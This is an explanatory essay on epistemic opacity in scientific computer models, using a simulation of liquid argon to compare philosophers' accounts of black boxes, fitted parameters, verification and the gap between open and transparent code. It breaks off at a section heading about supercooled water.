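# Epistemic opacity in computational models: fitted parameters and the black-box worry in science

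## What is a computational model made of?

A computational model is a mathematical description of some part of the world that a computer can work through. Chemists use such models to predict the properties of liquids and drugs, and climate scientists use them to estimate how the planet will warm. A simulation is a run of the model that imitates a process, usually step by step through time. Scientists first used computer simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics, just after the Second World War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), their use has since spread to fields including astrophysics, economics and medicine.

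Philosophers of science call a model epistemically opaque when the people who use it do not know how it produces its results. One cause is the amount of calculation, since nobody can follow a billion additions. A less discussed cause is the fitted parameter, a number in the model's equations that somebody adjusted until the output matched chosen data.

Both causes are easier to understand if we follow one model throughout. Liquid argon is a good choice because it is simple: its atoms are round and do not bond with one another. Argon is a gas that turns liquid at about −186 °C. In 1964 the physicist Aneesur Rahman simulated the liquid as 864 moving particles on a CDC 3600, a mainframe that took 45 seconds for each round of the calculation. This was probably the first molecular dynamics simulation (one that follows the motion of individual atoms) to use what is now the standard formula for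 such atoms, according to *Crystal Nucleation in Liquids* (2016). Students now repeat it as an exercise.

### From atoms to equations

The model rests on the old idea that a liquid behaves as it does because of the way its particles move, attract and repel one another. A model builder has to decide how much detail about each particle to include. Real argon atoms have electrons, which obey quantum mechanics, but quantum calculations for large numbers of molecules remain mostly out of reach. So the model treats each atom as a small body that obeys Newton's laws. It also assumes that atoms interact only in pairs, and that the force between two of them does not depend on where the others are. In their account of the argon model, the engineer Hans Hasse and the philosopher Johannes Lenhard call this a common simplification, made because the full problem is basically infeasible (Hasse and Lenhard,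 in *Traveling With TARDIS*). Even with this simplification, 864 atoms make 372,816 pairs. Theorists settled these matters long ago, and most people who run an argon model today adopt these choices without noticing them.

Next the model needs a formula for the energy of a pair of atoms at any distance. The usual choice is the Lennard-Jones potential, in which atoms repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly further out. Its two adjustable numbers are σ (sigma), roughly the diameter of the atom, and ε (epsilon), the strength of the attraction. A force field is a set of formulas and fitted parameters that gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, and argon's is about as small as one can be. The rest follows from textbook mechanics. The slope of the energy curve gives the force F on each atom, and Newton's second law gives the acceleration, a = F/m,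 where m is the atom's mass.

### From equations to a program

Those equations describe smooth, continuous motion, and nobody can solve them on paper for 864 atoms at once. A computer gets round this by chopping time into short steps of length Δt. One common recipe, velocity Verlet, works like this for each atom:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t)Δt + ½a(t)Δt²

v(t + Δt) = v(t) + ½[a(t) + a(t + Δt)]Δt

Here x is position and v is velocity. The program computes all the forces, moves every atom a little, computes the forces again at the new positions, updates the velocities, and starts over. Rahman, who used a slightly different method, took 780 steps of 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so his run covered less than eight trillionths of a second. The computer only approximates the original equations, and the quality of the approximation depends on the step, Δt.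 The person running the simulation usually picks Δt but uses a method designed by specialists.

Modellers also have to compromise on size. Patrone and Dienstfrey (2018) calculate in *Uncertainty Quantification for Molecular Dynamics* that a snapshot of one cubic millimetre of carbon would fill about five billion terabytes of memory. Modellers therefore simulate a tiny box and treat it as if copies of it filled all of space, so that an atom that leaves through the right wall comes back in through the left. To save computing time, they also ignore forces beyond a certain distance, called the cut-off.

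A programmer then writes all this down as source code, text in a language that people can read. One example is argon.f, a small program that HUFOCW hosts. It is in Fortran, an old language that scientists still use. Lines that begin with the letter c are comments for human readers, and according to one of them, the program handles 64 argon atoms. Further down, the code has variables named sigma, epsilon and delt, the last of which is the time step. A computer cannot run this text directly, so another program, a compiler, translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that the computer can execute but people cannot easily read. Someone who has only the binary can feed it different inputs and observe the outputs, but will have a hard time finding out whether it applies a cut-off, or which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also warns that changing the language,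 compiler or machine can often change the results.

Rahman's program was also written in Fortran, except for the slowest parts, which were in machine language. Few researchers who run simulations now write their own programs. According to Hasse and Lenhard, until about 1990 researchers travelled to the computers and to the people who knew the software, but since then they have been able to get the software as packages. One widely used package, LAMMPS, can simulate argon, steel or a polymer from a short file of instructions. The person who relies on a result now usually doesn't know the person who chose the recipe.

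### Where the parameter values come from

At this point the program could describe many substances, since only the mass of the atom is specific to argon. The values of ε and σ make it a model of argon. These are parameters, numbers in a model's equations that must be set before the model can run. Argon's two values do not come from theory, so modellers find them by fitting. They guess a pair of values, run the simulation, and compare some property of the simulated liquid, such as its density or viscosity, with the measured one. Then they adjust the values and run it again until the match is close enough. Hasse and Lenhard point out that the resulting values depend on which measurements the modellers choose to match and how close a match they accept.

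Specialists do this work and publish the values, and others copy them, sometimes for decades. Rahman used a σ of 3.4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and an ε equivalent to a temperature of 120 kelvin. Sixty-one years later, *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics* (2025) uses the same values for argon, with ε given as 0.0103 electronvolts, equivalent to 120 kelvin. The cut-off did change, from about 7.7 ångströms to 10, and the time step fell from 10 femtoseconds to 1. Two people may therefore both report that they simulated "Lennard-Jones argon" with the standard parameters and still have run slightly different models.

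In chemistry, "parameterisation" means defining and fitting a model's parameters, as above, but in climate science it means replacing a process that is too small for the model with a simpler formula. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes many kilometres wide. A cloud can easily be smaller than a box, so the model cannot follow the cloud's internal motions. Instead, it uses a rule of thumb to estimate the amount of cloud in a box from the box's average humidity and temperature. This rule also has parameters, which climate modellers adjust to match observations, a process called "tuning" or "calibration".

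A neural network is also a formula with fitted parameters. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this over many layers. To fit the weights, a training algorithm compares the network's output with known examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The argon model has two fitted parameters, while a network may have billions, and no one decides beforehand what any single weight stands for. The 2025 argon runs served as training data for a learned model. The data consisted of pairs of snapshots 16 femtoseconds apart, so that the learned model could cover in one step what the ordinary program covers in sixteen.

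### The run and what comes out

The user still has to choose how many atoms to simulate, at what density and temperature, from what starting positions, and for how long. NPTEL's *Classical Molecular Dynamics*, an Indian course text, has students put 64 atoms on a regular lattice in a cubic box about 14.5 ångströms wide. The 2025 runs also began from a crystal lattice, with random velocities typical of 80 kelvin. The program then ran for 100,000 steps only to remove the effects of this artificial start, and for another 10,000 to collect data.

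What comes out is a very long table of positions and velocities, and hardly anyone wants to know where atom 212 went. The motion is chaotic in any case: two runs that begin almost identically soon drift apart, so the path of a single atom predicts nothing about a real one. The useful output is an average. If G is some property of the liquid and G₁, G₂ and so on are its values in successive snapshots, the estimate is

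⟨G⟩ ≈ (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

Rahman used this method to compute how atoms arrange themselves around a neighbour and how fast they diffuse through the liquid. The arrangement agreed well with experiment, but the diffusion rate was 15 per cent too low. He also found that after about a third of a trillionth of a second, an atom tends to be moving backwards because it has bounced off the cage of its neighbours. This would have been hard to see in a laboratory.

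The scientist who writes the paper takes the last step, from the model's output to a statement about the world. In *From fifty years ago, the birth of modern liquid-state science* (2016), the chemist David Chandler credits Rahman with being the first to take this step for a real liquid. Earlier simulators had worked with hard spheres and chains of oscillators, which they regarded as instructive toy models. Chandler also praises the simulation for leaving theorists no arbitrary fitting parameters. This is true for a theorist who wants to explain the simulated liquid, where the forces are known exactly, but the claim needs qualifying for argon because the simulation's inputs included two fitted numbers.

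### Two kinds of checking

If a simulated viscosity differs from the measured one, the cause could be a programming error, a time step that is too long, poor values of ε and σ, or the assumption that atoms interact only in pairs. Hasse and Lenhard distinguish four quantities: the liquid's true viscosity, the viscosity that the model's equations imply, the simulated value and the measured value. Only the simulated and measured values are available for comparison. The viscosity that the equations imply is unknown because nobody can solve them exactly, which is why the simulation was needed.

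Verification means checking whether the code carries out the intended recipe and whether the recipe comes close to a true solution of the equations. Daan Frenkel, a leading figure in molecular simulation, recommends testing programs against results that theory gives exactly (Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*). For example, the average kinetic energy of the atoms has a known value at each temperature, and a program that gives a different value has a fault. Another common test is to shorten the time step and see whether the answer stops changing, although chaos makes it necessary to compare averages rather than paths. Verification does not require laboratory measurements. When early simulators studied whether hard spheres freeze, Berni Alder's molecular dynamics and a rival method based on random sampling at first disagreed, and some notable people suspected the rival method. The fault was in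 Alder's runs, which had not had time to settle, as Chandler recounts. No measurement could have resolved the disagreement, because no substance consists of perfectly hard spheres.

Validation means checking whether the model represents its target well enough for the purpose at hand, which requires laboratory experiments. Rahman's model passes for the structure of liquid argon, but whether it passes for diffusion depends on whether a 15 per cent discrepancy matters for the intended use. Frenkel cautions that agreement with experiment does not show that a force field is correct, only that it is "good enough". The comparison has to be repeated for a new class of molecules or for conditions outside those already tested. Modellers also sometimes choose equations precisely because their errors cancel the errors of the time-stepping, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg argues from such cases that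 verification and validation are not cleanly separable.

### The black box

Someone who skips all this and just uses the output is treating the model as a black box. The phrase comes from electrical engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), described the original problem. An engineer is given a sealed box with terminals and must deduce what is inside by applying voltages to the inputs and observing the outputs. In one real case, a secret, sealed bomb-sight had developed a fault, and somebody had to decide without opening it whether it was worth repairing. The historian Peter Galison, interviewed by Sina Najafi in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), traces the term to radar work in the Second World War, where it meant a circuit that did its job without the user needing to understand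 its layout. The worry about models concerns scientists who, like the radar operators and unlike Ashby's engineer, are content not to know what is inside, even though the source code is often free to download.

The worry is that a scientist may report a result without knowing what produced it. Patrone and Dienstfrey see a real benefit in packages that hide detail, which let many more people use molecular dynamics. But they have also met the belief that "a result is correct because the simulation did not crash". This mistake is easy to make. For example, many programs save time by updating each atom's list of neighbours only every ten steps or so. This works very well in many cases. When it is used carelessly, the program rarely stops, but the simulated liquid behaves in ways that no real liquid could. *The good, the bad and the user in soft matter simulations* (2016) always places the blame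 for such results on the user, even when others have used the same settings extensively. But Patrone and Dienstfrey add that even experts can find it difficult to judge the quality of a simulation. A duty to check everything is not much help to someone who cannot tell what a good result would look like.

How serious the worry is depends on several questions that people tend to treat as one. What does a person have to know about a model before it stops being opaque to them, and does it count if somebody else knows it? Is open source code enough? What goes into a parameter during fitting, and can anyone recover it afterwards? Chemists have quarrelled over hidden parameters, and climate modellers have a related difficulty in judging one part of a tuned model separately from the rest. Whether scientists actually use models as black boxes, and whether any harm has come of it, are empirical questions.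 Philosophers disagree about whether a result that nobody can trace may still deserve belief. Neural networks may only enlarge these problems, or they may add a new one. It is also unsettled whether a network that scientists use in research has to be interpretable, meaning that people can understand how it reaches its outputs.

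## What makes a model epistemically opaque?

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, made opacity a regular topic in the philosophy of science. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he called many simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps between the starting state and the final one. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, turned this remark into a definition: a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it. Most later writers either use this definition or try to improve it.

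Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. A student running the argon program may not know that it ignores forces beyond a cut-off distance until they read the manual, whereas the programmer knew this all along. By this standard, nearly everything is opaque to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the binding of books as an example, and reports the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's objection that calling a particular technology opaque therefore reveals little about it.

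Under Humphreys's stronger notion, a process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. The student can overcome ordinary opacity by reading a manual, but not opacity that comes from the limits of the human mind. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people.

### Counting the steps

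Some arithmetic shows what kind of impossibility he means. If N particles interact in pairs, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 particles this gives

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs.

The program works out a force for each pair at every time step, so a run of a million steps takes

499,500 × 1,000,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ pair calculations.

A person who checked one of these calculations every second, without sleeping, would need about 16,000 years. Even that pace is far too fast, since each calculation involves a distance in three dimensions and a twelfth power. At one a minute, the job would take about 950,000 years. A cut-off lets the program skip distant pairs, but checking the rest would still take far longer than a lifetime. With steps of one femtosecond, all these calculations would cover only a billionth of a second of the liquid's behaviour.

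Rahman's 1964 run was much smaller. His 864 atoms and 780 steps needed at most 291 million pair calculations, which forty people working office hours could check in about a year at the same generous rate. So some simulations are small enough for people to check. Humphreys mentions that the first versions of the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation were done by hand. But he thinks almost all contemporary simulations are impossible for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

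The words "in practice" matter a great deal to Humphreys. *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, by Durán, quotes at length a passage from Humphreys's 2004 book that describes a computation slowed down until a person could examine each step. The computation would then become transparent, so Humphreys concludes that the need for speed is the root cause of opacity in this area. He still thinks the problem is real. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting, however sound its equations, and so would a check that took as long. A 2026 essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber includes the time limit in its definition of what it calls "Humphreys opacity", in which the responsible person cannot follow the steps from input to output in a timely manner.

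The exact meaning of "impossible" here is harder to state. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) settle for a common-sense reading, in which people have limited time, space and mental capacity. They argue that logical impossibility is too strict, because a person could live for 16,000 years and check sums throughout without contradiction. Metaphysical impossibility would require an agreed account of what is essential to being human, which philosophers have lacked since Aristotle. Physical impossibility depends on the physical theory one adopts.

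Humphreys sees essential opacity as part of a larger problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament. Philosophers from Locke to Kuhn treated science as something people do and judge. Computers now do parts of it better than anyone can, so people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. In the present "hybrid scenario", people and machines share the work. Humphreys sets aside an "automated scenario" in which machines do all of it. People have always studied the world through representations, but the older ones were made to suit human minds, whereas a simulation also has to suit the machine. In the argon model, for example, a reader can easily grasp Newton's second law, but time is divided into a million steps to suit the computer.

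### Is any of this new?

Humphreys wrote his 2009 paper in reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought that philosophers had greatly exaggerated the novelty of simulation. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss accept that computers have given science powerful new tools. But they argue that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems", and that the problems people discuss are mostly old ones about models.

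Frigg and Reiss argue that if simulators study a parallel world, as some writers had said, so does a biologist who gives mice cancer to learn about people, or an engineer who tests a model wing in a wind tunnel. Physicists working with pencil and paper also use the approximations and fudge factors that others had pointed to in simulations. On whether to believe a result, Frigg and Reiss regard verification as a mathematical matter and say that validation raises a serious philosophical question for every model.

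Frigg and Reiss illustrate the point with a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. Mathematicians can write down a formula for the motion when the hinge is locked, but a computer has to approximate the motion when the hinge is free. Yet the symbol for the angle at the hinge still refers to that angle. Frigg and Reiss say that if someone discovered a new kind of function that solved the free pendulum, this would be an advance in mathematics, but nobody would have to rethink how the model relates to the world.

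Humphreys replies that something important would change, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. He accepts that the symbols would keep their meaning, but holds that applying a model takes more than knowing what they mean, since someone also has to get from the equations to a number on a real machine in a reasonable time. He dismisses the suggestion that a future computer might calculate everything instantly as "a philosophical fantasy". He adds that even if new mathematics one day replaced simulation, the present methods would still deserve study, as Ptolemy's scheme for the planets does.

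Both sides seem to have a point in the case of the argon model. σ is roughly the diameter of an atom whether or not anyone can solve the equations, as Frigg and Reiss would insist. But if there were an exact formula for the liquid's viscosity in terms of σ and ε, a chemist could see from it how the viscosity depends on each. Without one, the chemist has to run the program to find out, even though the model's relation to argon is the same in both cases.

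Another essay on Crooked Timber (2026) objects that opacity is not new, since people recognised opaque processes in nature, the mind and society long before computers. For a very long time they used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see but whose workings they could not. This is a fair point about opacity in general, but Humphreys makes the narrower historical claim that before the 1940s, theoretical scientists had no way to automate the route from a theory to its applications so that parts of it became inaccessible to them. Until then, scientists could generally follow their own calculations, even when the natural processes they studied were opaque.

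### Which elements are relevant?

The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is a weak point in the definition. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) first asks what it means to know such an element. It could mean knowing that a certain step exists, what it is for, what number it produced, or whether that number is correct. He then asks how large an element is, which leads to a dilemma.

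Suppose the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated liquid at a given time. These seem relevant, but they are few enough for a scientist to examine, so the simulation is not opaque. Now suppose they are small, such as a single addition in calculating the force on one atom. Nobody could know all of these, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to. Humphreys says that a mathematician may treat a step in a proof as too trivial to count, and that philosophers have long argued over whether users of an instrument must know how it works inside. If the small steps are irrelevant, not knowing them does not make the simulation opaque either.

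Letting each person decide what is relevant does not help because, as Beisbart points out, a process would then stop being opaque to anyone uninterested in its details. The argon program, for example, would be transparent to a student who only wanted a plot to hand in.

Durán and Formanek offer a repair by treating the process as a justification, an argument from premises to a conclusion, whose steps are the relevant elements. A process is then opaque to a person who does not have access to all the steps and cannot survey them. A person may lack access because the computer produces and discards the steps too quickly. But a complete printout would not be enough, because somebody would still have to check it. A justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and a person can check it in a finite time.

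The idea of surveyability comes from a dispute about mathematical proof. The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, they used a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 configurations had a certain property, which nobody could have done by hand in a reasonable time. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof, unlike traditional ones, was not surveyable, since mathematicians could not check it definitively for themselves. Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration with a computer's help. A modeller who checks one argon program with another can make the same reply. So whether a simulation is surveyable depends partly on whether the checker may use machines.

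The repair avoids Beisbart's dilemma because nobody can check the whole million-step argon run by hand, however one divides it up. The repair also explains why some details don't matter to opacity. Durán and Formanek imagine someone who understands a computer's circuits and writes a machine-code program that only prints "hello world". This person can justify every step from what they already know, without thinking again about how each circuit adds two digits, so the program is not opaque to them.

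Taken literally, however, the finite-time condition excludes very little, because 16,000 years is finite. Durán and Formanek say that how much time is too much depends on the nature of the person, which is sensible but makes the boundary vague. Beisbart further objects that unsurveyability is a new name for a familiar difficulty, since modellers already know that they cannot verify a program by hand and therefore test it on problems with known answers. He also objects that a person could check every step and still find the simulation opaque.

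### Checking every step without understanding

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked that they are correct. She may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next without grasping that the first fact helps to explain the second. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. Beisbart concludes that Susan has knowledge of the simulation but does not understand it.

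Humphreys had already come close to this point in his 2009 paper, which quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg. Weinberg imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and he asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. The equivalent for argon is the long table of positions and velocities. Someone who checked every entry might still not know why the atoms diffuse as fast as they do.

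Beisbart therefore proposes a different definition, under which a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He has in mind scientists who know the model, have built the simulation and have just run it for the first time. He uses "outcome" to mean a fact about the simulated system, such as the diffusion rate of simulated liquid argon, even if real argon behaves differently.

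Beisbart distinguishes knowing why an outcome arose from understanding why. Any outcome can be explained in terms of the computer's electronics, its computations, or the model itself. The first two explanations are far too long for anyone to know, but the third is fairly short. For argon, it consists of the atoms' starting positions and velocities, the forces between them, Newton's second law, and the assurance that the program has solved the equations well enough. Getting that assurance takes work, but modellers can often do it through verification. So Beisbart thinks it is not too difficult to know why an outcome arose.

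Understanding why is much harder. Beisbart borrows an account from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which a person who understands an outcome can also work out how it would change if its causes changed a little, and what change in the causes would produce a slightly different outcome. His example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which predicted a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who fully understood this outcome could say what the figure would be under a different rule for clouds, or how to alter the model so that it gave 0.32 metres. Beisbart says this is extremely difficult. A chemist using the argon model faces a similar difficulty. Stronger attraction between the atoms should presumably slow their diffusion, but few people could say how much slower it would be if ε rose by five per cent.

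Beisbart accepts that it helps if the chemist changes ε and runs the program again. Climate scientists do this too, and after enough runs they may develop a feel for how the model behaves. But one study found that a single simulated month took about four hours of processor time, even with a low-resolution version of HadCM3. An answer that takes so much extra computing is still difficult to get, which is all Beisbart's definition requires. He also thinks this experience mostly lets people predict the direction of a change, when they often need its size.

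This part of Beisbart's reply is more convincing for the climate model than for the argon model. A modern computer can run a small argon model many times, so a student could graph diffusion against ε in an afternoon. By Beisbart's standard, the argon model is therefore much less opaque than HadCM3, which seems right. But this standard also makes opacity depend on computing power, so opacity will fall as computers improve, even if no one learns any new physics. Faster computers would not, however, help a person check 5 × 10¹¹ pair calculations by hand.

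### Where does the mistake lie?

A modeller may understand why the simulated liquid behaves as it does without knowing why it resembles, or fails to resemble, the real one. This follows if, as Winsberg argues, modellers cannot cleanly separate verification from validation. They test the equations and the calculation together by comparing the output with known facts, and trust the combination if the output matches.

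In the early twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem observed that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. If the prediction fails, any of the assumptions behind it may be at fault. Frigg and Reiss see the same problem in simulations. When a model with an exact solution disagrees with the data, they say, scientists can at least blame the model's assumptions, provided the algebra is correct. When a simulation disagrees, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the algorithm, or both. Even when a simulation agrees with the data, two errors may have cancelled each other out, so it is risky to apply the model to a new case. Frigg and Reiss concede that computational models do bring a new problem in this sense, though they regard it as Duhem's problem in a new setting.

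Rahman's diffusion rate, which was 15 per cent too low, shows how this kind of opacity differs from the others. Checking all 291 million pair calculations and finding no mistake would rule out arithmetic errors, but it would not reveal whether the parameters or one of the model's assumptions made the rate too low. The good agreement on the arrangement of the atoms would not prove that every parameter and assumption was right either.

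According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frigg and Reiss are also wrong to treat verification as purely mathematical, because whether a computed solution is close enough to be useful is a practical question. Frigg and Reiss accept that modellers verify and validate at the same time, but insist there are still two questions worth asking. They seem right. A chemist who wants to reuse Rahman's σ and ε in another program needs to know whether the values suit argon or only suited Rahman's way of calculating, but may not be able to find out.

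### Can a modeller reduce opacity?

San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that Humphreys's definitions naturally make opacity a matter of degree, although people often discuss it as all or nothing. Two people may know different amounts about the same process, and one person may learn more about it over time. Even essential opacity can vary, because some processes exceed a person's abilities by more than others. But a person can never know everything about an essentially opaque process, however much they learn.

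San Pedro's example is an ordinary pendulum of length L that makes an angle θ with the vertical. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, it obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro treats this equation as one that a computer has to solve numerically. But for small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 10 degrees they differ by about half a per cent. If one replaces sin θ with θ, the equation has a simple solution:

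θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle from which the pendulum starts. Anyone who knows school trigonometry can see from this that a longer pendulum swings more slowly. San Pedro concludes that modellers can use expert knowledge to reduce opacity, and sometimes to remove it, so that simulations are not always opaque to people.

He considers the objection that once there is a formula, there is no longer a computer simulation. He replies that "simulation" can cover the whole process of choosing, simplifying and solving a model. This is partly a matter of terminology. A more substantial worry is that the formula solves only an easier problem. At 90 degrees, θ exceeds sin θ by 57 per cent, so the original equation is as opaque as before for large swings. Similarly, if liquid argon becomes a thin gas, a short calculation from σ and ε gives its pressure to a good approximation, but a chemist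 who wanted to know about the liquid has learned little.

San Pedro also raises, but does not settle, the possibility that expert knowledge only moves the opacity somewhere else. The user of a simplified model may not know why the simplification is safe, or when it stops being safe. This is a real possibility in the argon model, where most users trust specialists' judgment that it is safe to ignore forces beyond the cut-off.

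### Is the person always the obstacle?

In all these accounts, something is opaque because of what a person does not know, cannot check or finds difficult. Julian Newman, whose view Durán and Formanek discuss, blames opacity on the people who write the software. He argues that a well-designed program, with separate parts and good ways to find errors, need not be opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good design itself creates some opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one part from those who work on another. Nobody could manage a large program otherwise.

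Philosophers have attributed opacity to human nature, a lack of technical skill, and a failure to follow good practice. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some simulations and machine-learning systems have opacity that does not arise from such limits, does not respond to changes in them, and cannot be explained by them. One way to test this claim is to imagine someone who works a trillion times faster. The 5 × 10¹¹ pair calculations would give them no trouble, so that obstacle does depend on the person.

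A better candidate is the number of routes through a program. Each choice between two courses of action can double the number of possible routes. Twenty-seven such choices allow more than 100 million routes, and 300 would allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The argon program makes one such choice, whether a pair of atoms lies within the cut-off, for every pair at every step. Symons and Horner (2014) argue in *Software Intensive Science* that this limits the usual ways of correcting errors. A factory can test a sample of light bulbs and estimate how many of the rest are faulty. But mistakes in software do not occur at random, so finding none on a thousand routes may be little evidence that the next one is sound. The only sure method is to test every route, which would take far too long for most scientific software.

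Neither a faster person nor a faster computer would solve this problem. Still, it is debatable whether the obstacle is independent of the checker, since it arises because every checker, human or machine, is finite. A missing record is perhaps a clearer case of an obstacle that does not depend on the checker. If the people who fitted the parameter ε never wrote down which measurements they used, even the most brilliant reader could not find this out by studying the program. Secrecy has a similar effect, although somebody still knows the answer.

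### One model, several verdicts

The definitions mostly agree about a typical large simulation but differ in less typical cases, as three versions of the argon model illustrate. In the first, a student follows two atoms for ten steps, checks all the arithmetic by hand, and copies ε from a published paper without knowing how the value was obtained. In the second, a competent modeller runs 1,000 atoms for a million steps for the first time. In the third, a veteran who has already done hundreds of other runs does the same large run, and can predict quite accurately how the outcome will change with ε.

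| Account of opacity | Student, two atoms | Newcomer, large run | Veteran, large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys, ordinary | Depends on whether the fitting of ε is a relevant element | Opaque | Opaque |
| Humphreys, essential | Not opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Durán and Formanek | Not opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Beisbart | Hardly opaque | Opaque | Much less opaque to the veteran |
| Winsberg's problem | Arithmetic cleared, but ε and the force formula still in doubt | Opaque | Opaque, unless separate tests locate the errors |
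| San Pedro | Low | High | Lower, but not zero |

The accounts differ most on the veteran. For Durán and Formanek, experience makes no difference, because nobody can survey the large run. Beisbart cares about the ability to reason from causes to outcomes, which the veteran has to a high degree. But Beisbart would still call the method opaque, because he judges it by a scientist's first encounter with it. Even a veteran who predicts the model's behaviour very well may not know whether it matches real argon because ε is right or because two mistakes cancel.

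The student's case matters more for fitted parameters. Durán and Formanek ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and the value of ε is one of the premises. A person who has checked every step from there has surveyed the whole argument, even if the value came from a bad measurement or a typing error. Beisbart's definition also concerns what happens inside the model once it is set up, so the student can understand the outcome without knowing where ε came from. Only Humphreys's ordinary definition allows the fitting to count as something the student ought to know, because he never says exactly which elements are relevant. Humphreys does observe in his 2004 book, in a sentence that Durán quotes, that scientists may have excellent reasons for choosing a family of models and still "have only empirical methods available" for finding the right parameter values.

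## Is a model with open source code transparent?

A model with open source code is not necessarily transparent. A model is open if people have permission and practical access to read its code, parameters and data. It is transparent to a person only if they can also know and understand its relevant workings. For example, anyone can download and read argon.f, the small Fortran program for 64 argon atoms, but someone who doesn't know Fortran will learn very little from it. People often confuse openness with transparency because publishing a model is the obvious way to end secrecy about it. But a model can be opaque for other reasons, which publication may not address.

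### Why a reader may fail to understand

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separates three sources of opacity: a company or state may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or it may be so large and complex that even experts cannot follow it. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and training or a competent adviser can make up for a lack of skill, but complexity is harder to remedy. Burrell, writing about machine learning, attributes this third kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematics in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

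In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel considers only the opacity that troubles competent people with full access to a system. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the machine and input data used.

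A person can have any one of these without the others. A chemist may know that an argon program uses velocity Verlet and the Lennard-Jones potential, but not know how the code applies the cut-off. The programmer who wrote the cut-off may not know which values of σ and ε produced the graph in a published paper.

Structural transparency requires understanding how the parts of the code work together, which takes more than reading it. Creel gives the example of ready-made Python functions for integration, which may accept a scientist's data and return a number without doing the calculation the scientist intended. The scientist is unlikely to discover this by tracing their own code line by line, because the mistake is a wrong expectation about someone else's code. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey met a similar problem when they ran the same model in two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB.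 The comparison exposed previously unknown coding errors, although anyone could download both packages.

Even someone who understands the code may be misled by a particular run. Creel mentions telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Hocquet and Wieber cite a more ordinary case in *Epistemic Issues in Computational Reproducibility*. The result of a calculation that chemists use to help identify molecules depended on the computer's operating system. The scripts were public, but they relied on the system to list some files in a certain order, and not all systems did.

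### Open or closed, intelligible or not

A model can also be secret without being too complex to understand. COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it. But Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that its documentation suggests it is not too complex to understand. They take the point from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for interpretable models in such decisions. If the owner published the formula, a competent reader could presumably follow it.

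CovidSim, an epidemic model with 940 parameters, is the opposite case, since its code has been public since 2020. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023 without publishing its weights, presents both obstacles. The table sorts these models by whether a competent reader with full access could work out why they produce their results.

| | Intelligible | Not readily intelligible |
|---|---|---|
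| **Open** | argon.f | CovidSim |
| **Closed** | COMPAS, judging by its documentation | GPT-4 |

argon.f counts as transparent only by a fairly relaxed standard. By Humphreys's definition, a long enough run of even this program is opaque, because nobody can check all the steps. The line between open and closed code is also blurred. Hocquet and Wieber report that Gaussian, a well-known quantum chemistry package, comes with readable source code, but its licence forbids users to compile it with unsupported compilers. They add that some scientists deliberately make their open code hard to read because they fear competitors will steal it.

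Publishing COMPAS would not settle every doubt about it either. Creel points out that risk scores often rely on a person's number of previous arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same offence, the score will reflect this. A reader could study the formula and the code for a long time without discovering the bias, because it comes from how officials collected the data.

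### Seven years over supercooled water

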